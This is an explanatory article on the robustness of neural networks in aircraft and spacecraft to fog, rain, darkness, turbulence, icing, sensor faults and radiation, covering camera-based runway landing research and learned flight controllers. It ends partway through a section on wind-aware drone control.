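# Robustness of neural networks in aircraft and spacecraft under severe weather, sensor degradation and radiation

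## What are these networks, and where can weather, sensors and radiation reach them?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers are building such networks to find runways in camera images, estimate airspeed, steer aircraft, estimate the position of other spacecraft and process images in orbit. Robustness here means that a network keeps giving usable answers despite fog, turbulence, ice on the wing, a failing sensor or radiation that disturbs the chip it runs on.

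Interest in landing by camera comes largely from the lack of landing equipment at most airports. Some airliners can already land with no input from the pilot, but they need precise radio beams from an instrument landing system beside the runway. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an early account from an Airbus research centre in California, counts nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use. Fewer than 1,000 have any instrument landing system, and fewer than 100 have the version that supports a fully automatic landing. A camera and a network would need no equipment on the ground. In deep space, the appeal is that a vehicle that steers itself need not wait for commands from Earth (Rech, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*).

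### Training, inference and unfamiliar input

The basic unit of a network does very little. It takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a stored number, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The stored numbers w and b are the weights. The result a is an activation, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. For a camera image, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. A convolutional neural network, the usual design for images, slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so a painted runway edge produces the same response wherever it appears. The network uses the same weights for every image but recomputes its activations each time.

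Training sets a network's weights. Engineers repeatedly give the network an example with a known answer, measure the error in its output and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the trained network on new input to produce an output. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and its research partners, uses a small network for landing because it has to keep up with a live camera. In its standard form, that network has 9.9 million weights and needs about ten billion arithmetic operations to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels.

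The training pictures matter as much as the design. Acubed's team began with images from a few landings at Toulouse and had hand labels for only a small fraction of them. The engineers therefore used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the runway should appear in each picture. They also produced artificial pictures in a flight simulator, where they could choose the weather and the time of day. On that synthetic data the network found the runway from several miles away and usually estimated its distance to within a few percent. Angles were harder to estimate accurately, since an error of 0.1 degree is large when the glideslope range is only 0.7 degrees either way.

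The same team warned that a network trained only on images of sunny weather might struggle with clouds. Training constrains a network's outputs only for inputs that resemble the training examples. For other inputs, the network still returns a number, but it may be wrong. For example, a network that estimates distance to a runway will give a distance even for a picture of solid cloud. Many networks also produce a confidence score, but this offers limited protection because it comes from the same training.

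Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use. Not every shift is harmful. Acubed's network trained only on simulator images, and the team reports, without giving figures, that it did surprisingly well on real ones. The simulator presumably preserved the shapes that mattered, whereas fog can remove them. Shift can also come from sources other than weather. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor information alongside rare weather.

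Engineers try to limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It might specify a minimum visibility, a maximum crosswind and a list of airports. But the training data may cover this domain poorly. If the domain includes light fog and the training data has none, a shift can occur well within the domain.

### One landing, from camera to autopilot

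In the system of Klushyn and colleagues, a camera on the aircraft takes pictures from about 6 kilometres before the runway threshold until touchdown. For each picture, the network outputs the pixel positions of the four runway corners, with an ellipse around each corner showing how far off the position may be.

A geometric routine then turns pixels into a place in the air. The true coordinates of the corners stand in aeronautical databases, so the routine can search for the camera position from which those corners would appear at those pixels. It chooses the position t and rotation R that minimise this sum over the corners k:

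Σₖ (yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t))ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t))

Here yₖ is the pixel position the network predicts for a corner, Xₖ is the corner's known location, π is the camera's perspective projection and Cₖ describes the ellipse. A corner with a wide ellipse gets less weight. If the aircraft's inertial reference system supplies the rotation, only the position is unknown, and two corners can be enough to find it.

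Small pixel errors matter most when the aircraft is far from the runway. Suppose a camera spreads 1,024 pixels over 40 degrees and the runway is 45 metres wide. At 6,000 metres the runway is about 11 pixels across, so a one-pixel error in its width, taken alone, shifts the estimated distance by roughly 9 percent, or more than 500 metres. At 600 metres the same error shifts it by about 5 metres. Real systems use more than the runway's width, but Klushyn and colleagues found the same weakness at long range, where their position uncertainties were less trustworthy than the pixel uncertainties they were derived from.

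The position estimate then goes to an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's position and corrects it with each new measurement. The filter can also use satellite navigation, the instrument landing system, inertial sensors and the radio altimeter. It weights each source by its stated uncertainty, so the same camera error shifts the filter's estimate more when the camera's uncertainty ellipse is small. An autopilot can then compare the filter's estimate with the intended path and move the controls.

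### Where trouble enters

Disturbances can first reach the network through the scene itself. Fog scatters light from the runway and blurs its edges, while darkness leaves little visible except lights. Whether either condition is unfamiliar depends on the training set. Klushyn and colleagues used more than a million real images, including dusk, dawn and night, so a night landing at Atlanta was ordinary input. Fog at Charlotte was unfamiliar, and the network failed in several frames there without its uncertainty estimates consistently reflecting the failures.

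Even when the view is clear, a gust can roll the aircraft, which tilts the runway in the camera image and may blur it or push part of it out of frame. Ice changes the aircraft's shape and weight, so a learned controller trained on a clean wing is steering an aircraft that responds differently to the same control movements.

Sensors can also introduce errors. A camera adds noise in low light, dirt blocks a lens, ice blocks the tube that measures airspeed, and an inertial sensor drifts by small amounts that each look plausible. How a camera is mounted also matters. Klushyn and colleagues note that they treat the camera's calibration as exact in their geometry. Any remaining calibration error passes into the estimated position, and better uncertainty estimates in the image cannot remove it.

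The last point of entry is the computer, where an energetic particle can flip a bit in a stored weight, an activation or the logic that organises the calculation. Graphics processors and similar chips run thousands of operations in parallel, and Rech explains that one fault in the scheduler or shared memory is likely to corrupt many of them at once. He compares this to damage in an image, where a network will probably tolerate one bad pixel but may miss an object if a whole patch is bad.

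A network can be written as a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights. Fog, a dirty lens and the tilt caused by a gust all change x, so the computer evaluates the function correctly but returns a wrong answer. Ice on the wing may leave both x and the calculation intact and change only the output's effect on the aircraft. A bit flip leaves the input alone but alters w or disrupts the evaluation, and it can happen in clear weather with a perfect camera. If a particle strikes one of three identical computers, the other two will normally outvote it, but if all three process the same foggy picture, they will return the same wrong answer.

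Radiation can disturb electronics through a single particle strike, and it also damages them gradually as they absorb more of it. A single-event effect is any disturbance caused by one energetic particle, and it can happen at any point in a mission or not at all. Many such events only flip bits, which can be repaired by rewriting the memory or restarting the chip, but some destroy a component. Total ionizing dose is the radiation energy that a device has absorbed over time, measured in rad(Si), where one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram of silicon. As the dose builds up, charge collects in the chip's insulating layers, and the transistors switch at the wrong voltages and leak current. Eventually the device stops meeting its specification, and restarting it does not reverse the damage. Dose is mainly a concern for spacecraft, which spend years in space, whereas single-event effects also occur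 in aircraft, chiefly because of neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The neutron and heavy-ion beam experiments that Rech describes concern single-event effects and do not indicate how long a chip will last.

### How an error grows or dies away

A test on stored pictures treats each picture separately. In flight, the network's output moves the aircraft, and the new position determines the next picture. This closed loop can shrink an error or make it grow.

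Suppose a much simplified autopilot reads the network's estimate of the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline at each frame, then moves the aircraft back by half that estimate. The table tracks the true distance from the centreline, in metres, under three invented faults.

| | One wrong reading of 10 m, then correct ones | Every reading 10 m too far to the same side | Every reading shows 40% of the true distance, on the wrong side |
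|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After frame 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| After frame 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| After frame 3 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| After frame 4 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 10.4 |

The single bad reading pushes the aircraft 5 metres off, and later corrections bring it back. The constant bias carries it towards a line 10 metres from the centre, where the reading is zero and the autopilot stops correcting. In the last column, each correction goes the wrong way and the distance grows by a fifth per frame. More generally, if the network reports g times the true distance, each frame multiplies that distance by (1 − g/2). The distance shrinks when g is between 0 and 4 and grows outside that range, so a reading on the correct side can also destabilise the aircraft if it is more than four times the true distance. Real aircraft respond more slowly and have better autopilots, but the same three outcomes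 can occur.

The faults described earlier fit the table fairly well. A flipped activation is usually gone by the next frame, like the single bad reading. A flipped weight stays in memory until something rewrites it, so its effect can repeat in every frame. Fog can last for the whole approach. Klushyn and colleagues compute each position from a single image so that the Kalman filter can treat successive errors as unrelated. But if fog hides the same end of the runway in fifty consecutive images, it may well produce fifty related errors, and averaging will not remove them.

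Filtering does help against brief errors. Kartikeyan and Steck (2026), in *Vision Based Navigation System For An Aircraft in Approach Phase*, combined camera estimates with simulated inertial and radio-altimeter data in a flight simulator, on approaches of 3 and 10 nautical miles. Their filter smoothed noise, rejected isolated spikes and bridged gaps in the camera data, and it kept altitude errors on final approach below about 30 feet. The approaches were flown manually, so the experiment supports the accuracy of the estimates but not the stability of a control loop that steers by them. Closed loops that contain deep networks are hard to verify because the networks are complex, according to a University of Illinois thesis, *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, which calls for some combination of testing, formal analysis and knowledge of the safe operating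 conditions.

### What is in use in late 2026

Camera-based landing of airliners is still at the research stage. Eight years after launching its first project of this kind, Airbus (2026) announced a demonstration of its Vision Landing Application for June 2026 and described the technology as "far from commercial certification". Matthieu Gallas, who leads Airbus's autonomy work, told Wormald that the system must be able to handle adverse weather, among other things (*Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*).

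Smaller aircraft have carried comparable systems in flight tests. The Swiss company Daedalean flew its neural-network landing guidance in Florida in March 2021 with staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on board (AVweb, 2022). The company's own account, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), describes much the same chain of network, position calculation and filtering, with an added check for unfamiliar input.

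Airlines use machine learning every day for flight planning, maintenance and inspecting aircraft for damage, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. A system that spots other air traffic was closest to certification. An official of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) thought such a system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, but this forecast doesn't show that one was approved. The agency's general rules for AI were still a proposal in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

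By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that lands the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* doesn't mention a neural network in the system, so Autoland's success isn't evidence about learned vision.

In space, neural networks are more established in image processing than in steering. The European Space Agency's experimental Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, ran a network on board to discard cloudy images before transmission, a task in which a mistake means losing an image. Networks that estimate another spacecraft's position during an approach are still largely confined to research and laboratory tests. In 2022, Rech considered self-driving systems not yet reliable enough to be part of a space mission.

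## What do fog, rain, snow and darkness do to networks that find a runway?

A landing network can locate runway corners only if the camera records them. Fog hides the corners more the farther away they are, and a short formula from atmospheric optics gives the rate.

### How fog removes contrast

Let J be the brightness that a patch of ground would have in clean air, and A the brightness of the fog itself. Droplets scatter some of the patch's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. From distance d, the camera records

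I = J exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

where β is the strength of the scattering per metre. The second term is the same for a white runway marking and for the dark asphalt beside it, so it cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other. If C₀ is the difference between them in clean air, the difference that reaches the camera is

C = C₀ exp(−βd)

Weather reports give visibility, V, instead of β. If V is the distance at which contrast falls to 2 percent, β is about 3.9/V. Some meteorologists use 5 percent, which changes the constant to 3.0 and makes the results below slightly less severe. The table shows how much contrast remains.

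| Visibility | At 300 m | At 1,000 m | At 3,700 m (2 nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 12% | 0.08% | practically none |
| 1,500 m | 46% | 7% | 0.006% |
| 4,000 m | 75% | 38% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 m | 89% | 68% | 24% |

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness. If a runway marking and the asphalt differ by that whole range in clean air, they still differ by about 30 levels from 300 metres away when visibility is 550 metres, which is easily enough to tell them apart. From 1,000 metres away in the same visibility, they differ by a fifth of one level. The file will then usually hold the same number for both, in which case no detector can distinguish them. A camera that records finer steps of brightness helps little, because random sensor noise is normally larger than such a difference. Runway lights remain visible from further away because they start much brighter than their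 surroundings, but their light fades in the same way.

A network can therefore fail in fog for two reasons. In thin fog, the runway may still appear in the image, but the network misses it because its training images contained no fog. Training on foggy images can fix this. In thick fog, the runway doesn't appear in the image, so more training cannot help.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) shows both effects, although the targets are drones seen from the ground. The study added artificial fog to colour video at ten levels of severity. It compared a detector trained on clear images with one trained on clear and foggy images. The baseline was a version of YOLO, a family of fast networks that draw a box around each object they find.

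The usual score for such detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. For mAP50, a predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. mAP50-95 averages the score over overlap limits from 50 to 95 percent.

The detector's mAP50-95 fell by 96 percent between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, which roughly fits an exponential law, where the first increase in β removes more contrast than the next equal increase. Training on fog raised the score by up to 0.320 but lowered accuracy in clear sky by 9.1 percent, and the detector's performance still collapsed in the thickest fog.

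Results from road driving are quite different. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather* (2026), fog lowered one detector's mAP50 by only 0.15 percent. Distance may explain much of the difference. At a visibility of 500 metres, a car 30 metres ahead keeps about 79 percent of its contrast, while a runway 1,000 metres ahead keeps 0.04 percent. Fog test results are therefore of little use for landing without the visibility and the distance to the object.

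### Rain, snow, glare and darkness

Rain in the air also scatters light, and each drop on the lens bends light and distorts a patch of the image. A wet runway can reflect the sky, which brightens the normally dark asphalt and makes the white markings stand out less. Falling snow adds bright specks to the image. Snow on the ground is a bigger problem for a runway detector because it can cover the markings and edges even when the air is clear.

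Glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, which erases any detail in them. Light scattered inside the lens also lowers contrast elsewhere in the image. Shadows usually destroy less detail, but they add straight dark edges that can resemble the border of a runway.

At night the camera collects less light. A pixel that collects N photons has random noise of about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 100 to 10 when the count drops from 10,000 to 100. A longer exposure collects more light but smears the image if the aircraft is moving. If the camera has 1,024 pixels across 40 degrees, as in the earlier landing example, and the aircraft is rotating at 10 degrees per second, a 5-millisecond exposure smears the image by about 1.3 pixels. A 50-millisecond exposure smears it by about 13 pixels, which is more than the width of a distant runway.

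Darkness was also the worst condition for the road detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*. YOLO11m lost roughly half of its mAP50 at night and about 24 percent in both rain and snow. Two detectors of other designs lost 16 and 24 percent in snow, and 19 and 35 percent in rain, so the choice of network evidently matters a good deal in rain. The ranking of conditions may not hold for landing, however, because road scenes at night have headlights and street lamps, while a runway may have bright lights in a standard pattern or none at all.

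### From a misplaced corner to a wrong height

Weather that merely blurs a corner can still lead to a large error in position. Consider an aircraft in line with the runway, with its camera level. The two long edges of the runway converge in the picture, and the angle α between them depends only on the runway's width w and the camera's height h:

h = w / (2 tan(α/2))

The angle between the runway's edges in the image is narrower when the aircraft is higher. On a normal 3-degree approach, an aircraft 3,000 metres before the threshold is about 170 metres up. With the same camera and a runway 45 metres wide and 2,500 metres long, a network that places one of the near corners one pixel too far out lowers the height calculated from the edges to about 154 metres. At 1,000 metres before the threshold, where the true height is 68 metres, the same error changes the calculated height by 1.5 metres.

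Fog can make the geometric calculation less accurate even if it doesn't shift the detected corners. If it hides everything beyond the first 500 metres of runway, the visible edges are shorter and their angle is harder to measure. The error at 1,000 metres then doubles to about 3 metres. A full calculation that uses all the corners and a known camera attitude will do better, but it also loses accuracy when less of the runway is visible.

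Daedalean avoided using runway corners partly for this reason, and partly because trees or weather can hide them. Its network instead estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, such as the point where the edges would meet and the angles between lines. Ordinary software converts these into a position, using the runway's width from a database. On one test flight that width was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated both its height and its distance. Because both estimates are proportional to the width, they shrank by the same factor, and the angle of approach stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite-navigation track.

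### LARD and LARD 2.0: many runways, all in good weather

Most companies keep their landing images private, so *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) released a public set. It contains about 16,650 synthetic views of runways, made with Google Earth Studio from satellite imagery, and about 100 real frames taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. The main task covers only clear daylight, without cloud or precipitation, and the whole runway must be visible. In a harder task, a network trained on the synthetic images must find the same runways in real footage.

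*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expands this dataset to about 110,000 images from 260 airports. Each camera position is described once, in a file, and rendered with five tools: Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which drape satellite photographs over a model of the ground, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The weather is again good in every picture, because some of the tools cannot produce anything else, and the paper leaves cloud, night and seasons to future work. LARD 2.0 therefore cannot be used to test how a detector behaves in fog. It is useful here as a controlled test of how much the source of an artificial picture matters.

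The source of the training pictures matters a lot. The team trained eleven detectors of the same design on different mixtures of picture sources and tested them on airports that were absent from training. The detector trained only on X-Plane worked well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others. Training on Google Earth alone gave the best results of any single source, and training on all five sources did best on average. All these pictures were supposed to show runways in fine weather, so a change of rendering software was enough to make a detector perform poorly, even without bad weather.

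A second experiment tested detection just outside the operational design domain, which in LARD 2.0 is mainly a set of permitted aircraft positions and angles. The test images contained 8,178 runways seen from slightly outside those limits. A detector trained only on images from inside the limits found 4,632 of them, and one trained on both kinds found 7,808. The second detector scored lower when the team counted only runways inside the limits as correct, because its additional detections then counted as false alarms. The experiment varied only geometry, but if the same holds for weather, which is a guess, engineers who want reliable detection down to 4 kilometres of visibility should probably include images with somewhat lower visibility in the training data.

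The LARD 2.0 scores also show that a detector can find a runway without locating it precisely. The detector trained inside the limits scored 0.97 when its box had to overlap the true one by half, but 0.81 when the overlap had to be three quarters. In the landing systems described here, a later stage has to place features within about a pixel, and studies that report only boxes don't test that stage.

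### Glare and dusk in real flight

Daedalean's flights in Florida covered real light conditions but hardly any bad weather. The company mounted a 12.3-megapixel camera under the wing of a Cessna 182. It stated cautious limits: at least 4 kilometres of visibility, the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles, and a hard runway with snow-free markings. By the contrast law, 4 kilometres of visibility leaves 58 percent of the contrast at 0.3 nautical miles and 2.7 percent at 2 nautical miles. The company also translated its limits into ranges of image brightness, contrast and sharpness, which ordinary software can check.

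The system made mistakes even on the first flight, which took place in clear air with scattered clouds. At one runway that was not in the training data, it gave good guidance on two of four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its reported uncertainty was very high, and it withheld guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges made it look like a runway with two ends.

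The second flight began before sunset. The sun caused severe glare in the camera on the first few approaches, but the system performed well on all three approaches to another unfamiliar runway. The light then faded over seven approaches to a different airport. The system detected the runway from about 1.4 nautical miles on the first of these, and that distance shrank as the evening went on but stayed above 1 nautical mile. On the final landing, in low light well outside the stated limits, the system found no runway and did not engage.

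The FAA pilots on board reported that in the evening they could see a runway that the system did not detect. This was at least partly because the camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, which made its pictures darker than the pilots' view. With a more sensitive camera, the same network might have detected the runway in dimmer light.

Failing to detect a runway is fairly safe if the pilot has another means of landing. A wrong position given with high confidence is much worse, and Daedalean had designed a detector for unfamiliar images to catch such errors. It was unfinished, so the company switched it off for the flights. The detector uses four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Their outputs should be similar on familiar images. If the outputs differ widely or include large uncertainty estimates, the system rejects the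 image.

On stored images, this detector accepted 96.4 percent of genuine runway pictures, and 98.6 percent of the pictures it accepted contained a runway. The unfamiliar images in that test were patches that an earlier network had mistaken for runways, so the figures do not measure its response to fog or snow. The genuine runways it rejected were very near, very far away or hard to see. It might well reject foggy runways because they are also hard to see, which would be safe but would make the system unavailable when a pilot wants it. The later section on protections covers other kinds of runtime monitor and methods such as conformal prediction, which attach tested error margins to an output.

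### Rendered rain and generated fog

*Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (Pal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial images to study landing in bad weather. The team, from the avionics company Honeywell, flew a virtual aircraft towards Atlanta's airport in the Prepar3D flight simulator. Their dataset, AIRLAD, has 6,340 frames for each of rain, fog and snow.

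The simulator's weather varied too little for training, so the team added variety with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures from text descriptions. They trained it to produce mixtures such as fog with rain. The model also received a map of distances and an outline of the scene, which help it make distant fog thicker and keep the runway in the right place.

Another network learned the reverse, turning a picture with bad weather into a clear one. In the design, the pilot sees the cleared picture while a detector looks for the centreline, markings and runway numbers. Training the clearing network together with the generator's noise predictions improved it. In a test with pictures tilted by 5 degrees, this raised the detector's mAP50 from 0.79 to 0.88, so better clearing helped the detector on artificial weather.

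The contrast law limits what such a network can do in real fog. It can amplify any contrast that remains, but where there is none it can only fill in what runways usually look like. AIRLAD contains only Atlanta's airport, so the network might add convincing details from there to a picture of another airport. It could also leave out a vehicle that fog had completely hidden on the runway. A pilot could not easily tell which parts of the cleared picture came from the camera.

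Pal and colleagues give their main detection results by degree of tilt, as in a crosswind landing, with no separate scores for rain, fog and snow. The plain detector scored a mAP50 of 0.99 on upright pictures, 0.67 at 5 degrees and 0.10 at 10 degrees. A module that estimates the tilt and turns the picture back raised the score at 10 degrees to 0.79, but at 15 degrees even the corrected pictures gave only 0.46. Aircraft can bank this much in gusty air, so the detector can fail even on clear, well-lit pictures.

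An older study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont and colleagues, 2020), searched for dangerous conditions instead of choosing them in advance. It examined TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the runway's centreline. A controller steers by that estimate. VerifAI is a set of software tools that picks conditions, runs the simulation and checks whether the aircraft stayed close enough to the line. It can use earlier results to choose which conditions to test next.

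The team varied cloud, time of day and the aircraft's starting position in X-Plane, and found combinations in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They analysed these failures and retrained the network, which removed several of them. Because the network was steering, the search could also find closed-loop errors that build up over many frames. However, all the weather was rendered by X-Plane, the simulator whose images transferred worst in LARD 2.0. A failure found this way is a good reason to test that condition on a real runway, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the network is safe. Such a search can't replace formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists within stated limits.

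### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Artificial weather costs little and puts nobody at risk, and the runway's exact position in every picture is known. Pal and colleagues point out that an aircraft cannot fly through the same points at the same angles in rain, fog and sunshine. This makes matched real images almost impossible to collect and artificial ones hard to check.

The team checked the generator on one real photograph, taken during a clear-day landing in Brazil. The generator added rain, fog and snow, and the team judged that the results looked right and preserved the runway. The weather was still artificial, and looking right to a person is a poor test because a detector may depend on textures or noise that people ignore.

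Real fog differs physically from the simplest artificial fog, which applies the formula given earlier with a single β for the whole scene. Real fog often lies in layers or drifts in patches, so an aircraft descending towards a runway looks through air of changing density. Fog also puts halos around lights and wets the lens. A detector could learn to compensate for uniform fog and still fail when a bank of fog covers only the runway threshold.

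A network's accuracy on simulated images can be a poor guide to its accuracy on real runways. Daedalean used over 200,000 real images and about 30,000 rendered ones, with varied weather and sun positions. At one stage of training, the network's median error in the vertical position of the point where the runway edges meet was 0.5 pixels on simulated images held back from training and 16.8 pixels on real runways absent from its training data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the simulated test images closely resembled the simulated training images. Daedalean warned that the simulated score did not indicate performance in the real world.

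The network's uncertainty estimates were also wrong on the new runways. If the estimates are right and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of errors should fall within one standard deviation. For that same quantity, only 23 percent did. On the simulated images, 88 percent did, which would have suggested that the uncertainty estimates were too large.

Driving research offers some closer comparisons, with mixed results. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image-editing network to add weather to training pictures. The additional training raised the score for vehicles in fog from 0.515 to 0.558 but lowered it for vehicles in the default conditions from 0.600 to 0.576. The score for pedestrians in fog also fell, from 0.277 to 0.236, though by less than the stated margins of error. Generated fog seems to help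 with some objects, but a gain for one class is weak evidence of a gain for another.

*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) tests networks that label each part of a picture as road, vegetation and so on, under both real and artificial conditions. The score measures how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones. Real rain lowered it by about 8 percentage points for one version of the network and 23 for another. The artificial tests used fog and noise instead of rain, on a different collection of images, so they cannot show whether a simulation would have predicted those losses. The real rain pictures also came from different roads from those in the main tests, because the researchers did not want the car to get stuck in the mud on their track.

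The gap between 8 and 23 points suggests that an artificial rain test should at least rank the two networks correctly. Such a test could be valuable even if it gets the exact loss wrong, but engineers who rely on a test that reverses the ranking will choose the worse network.

For landing, the evidence supports using artificial weather to find faults and to widen training, but not yet to estimate how often a network will fail in real fog. To start comparing rendered fog with real fog, a team could fly one approach in fog and log the visibility. The LARD 2.0 software accepts recorded flight paths, so the team could then render the same path with fog of the same density in a simulator that supports it. If the network's errors in locating the runway's corners grew at the same distances in both sets of pictures, the rendered fog would have passed a test that matters for landing. The team would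 need to repeat this at several airports and in several kinds of fog, and certification would have to settle how many approaches are enough.

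## What do turbulence and ice do to learned flight controllers?

A runway-finding network supplies only a position, which a controller must turn into movements of the rudder, elevator and ailerons or, on a drone, into motor speeds. Engineers traditionally write and tune control laws by hand, but several research teams have trained software to do some or all of this work. Turbulence temporarily pushes an aircraft off its path, while ice changes how the aircraft responds to its controls, sometimes until landing.

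### Learning before flight and during it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator because early attempts crash. At each time step, the network receives the aircraft's state, such as its speed, tilt and distance from the intended path, and outputs a control command. The simulator computes the aircraft's next state and a score called the reward. The training software adjusts the network's weights to make commands that led to high total rewards more likely. Researchers call the resulting network a policy.

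*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) trained a controller on a simulated drone, which earned 0.05 points for each step it stayed in the air. It lost one point per step for each metre of horizontal error and 100 points for hitting the ground or tilting too far, with small penalties for large or abrupt corrections. Training took about 3 million steps, after which the weights stayed fixed.

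An adaptive controller keeps learning during the flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built one for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It estimates the force of the wind as

f̂ = φ(x) a

where x is the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, φ is a network and a is a short list of coefficients. The team trained φ in advance, and its weights do not change in flight. Onboard software updates only a, about 50 times a second. It changes the coefficients when the estimated force differs from the force implied by the drone's acceleration, or when the drone strays from its path.

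Updating a few coefficients is much faster than retraining a network, and the resulting system is easier to prove stable. But any controller that learns in flight can respond to sensor noise or a delayed measurement as if the aerodynamics had changed.

### How simulators produce turbulence

Simulators usually generate gusts with one of two statistical models, both standard in aviation. The Dryden model filters a stream of unrelated random numbers so that each gust speed depends partly on the last. For gusts along the flight path, a simulator can calculate

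uₙ₊₁ = c uₙ + σ √(1 − c²) εₙ, with c = exp(−VΔt/L)

Here u is the gust speed, σ is the typical strength of the gusts, V is the airspeed, Δt is the time step and ε is a random number from a bell curve. L is a length scale, roughly the size of the largest gusts. With an airspeed of 8 m/s, a length scale of 10 m and 100 steps per second, c is 0.992. Each gust speed is then nearly the same as the previous one, but after about three seconds little of the original value remains.

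The von Kármán model specifies how much energy the gusts have at each length:

Φ(Ω) = σ² (2L/π) / [1 + (1.339 LΩ)²]^(5/6)

where Ω is 2π divided by the length of the gust. For short gusts, this energy falls in proportion to Ω^(−5/3), as it does in real turbulence. In the Dryden model it falls faster, in proportion to Ω^(−2). If L is 10 metres, gusts 0.6 metres long have nearly three times as much energy in the von Kármán model. A small drone will feel the difference more than an airliner, which is too large and heavy to respond much to such short gusts. The Dryden model remains popular because a simple filter reproduces it exactly.

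Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, points out that gusts in both models keep the same average strength throughout and follow a bell curve. A gust stronger than 4σ should therefore occur in only about 6 of every 100,000 readings. Both models leave out the quiet spells and violent bursts of real air, as well as organised structures such as vortices and gust fronts (lines along which the wind changes suddenly).

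Huang's simulator uses only the wind speed at the drone's centre, which is reasonable for a vehicle 22 centimetres across. But a vortex can roll an airliner by lifting one wing while pushing the other down, and a simulator that uses a single wind speed at the centre would not reproduce that roll.

Certification rules for large aircraft partly make up for the missing bursts by adding isolated gusts of a fixed shape:

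w = (wₘ/2) [1 − cos(2πs/d)]

The gust speed w rises smoothly to a peak wₘ and falls back to zero as the aircraft travels a distance s through a gust of length d. This tests the response to one strong gust, but not to several in quick succession.

### Learned controllers in simulated wind

Al Tasim and Sun simulated a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor in von Kármán turbulence. The drone has no wind sensor, but it must lean into the wind to hold its path, so its attitude and motor commands depend on the wind. One network estimates the mean wind from such data, with an error of about 1 m/s at any given moment and 0.4 m/s when averaged over a whole flight. A policy receives the estimate and adds corrections to a conventional controller's commands.

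The study compared 225 pairs of simulated flights, with the same path, wind and sensor noise within each pair. The policy reduced the average position error from 1.32 to 0.68 metres (48 percent) and had the smaller error in every pair. The table gives the average error in metres at each wind speed. These speeds are for a height of 10 metres, and the wind was stronger where the drone flew. In one example, a nominal 6 m/s became about 9.6 m/s.

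| Mean wind (m/s) | Conventional controller alone | With policy, wind estimate set to zero | With policy and wind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |

Al Tasim and Sun attribute nearly half of the total gain to the wind estimate, because setting it to zero removed that share. This may overstate the estimate's contribution, because they tested a policy trained with the estimate and did not train a second one without it. A second policy could have learned to infer some of the wind from the drone's tilt and position error, which it would still receive.

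The conventional baseline is also weak. It is a proportional-derivative controller, which pushes the drone back with a force proportional to its position error and damps its motion. If that force is K newtons per metre, a steady wind force F leaves the drone displaced by

e = F/K

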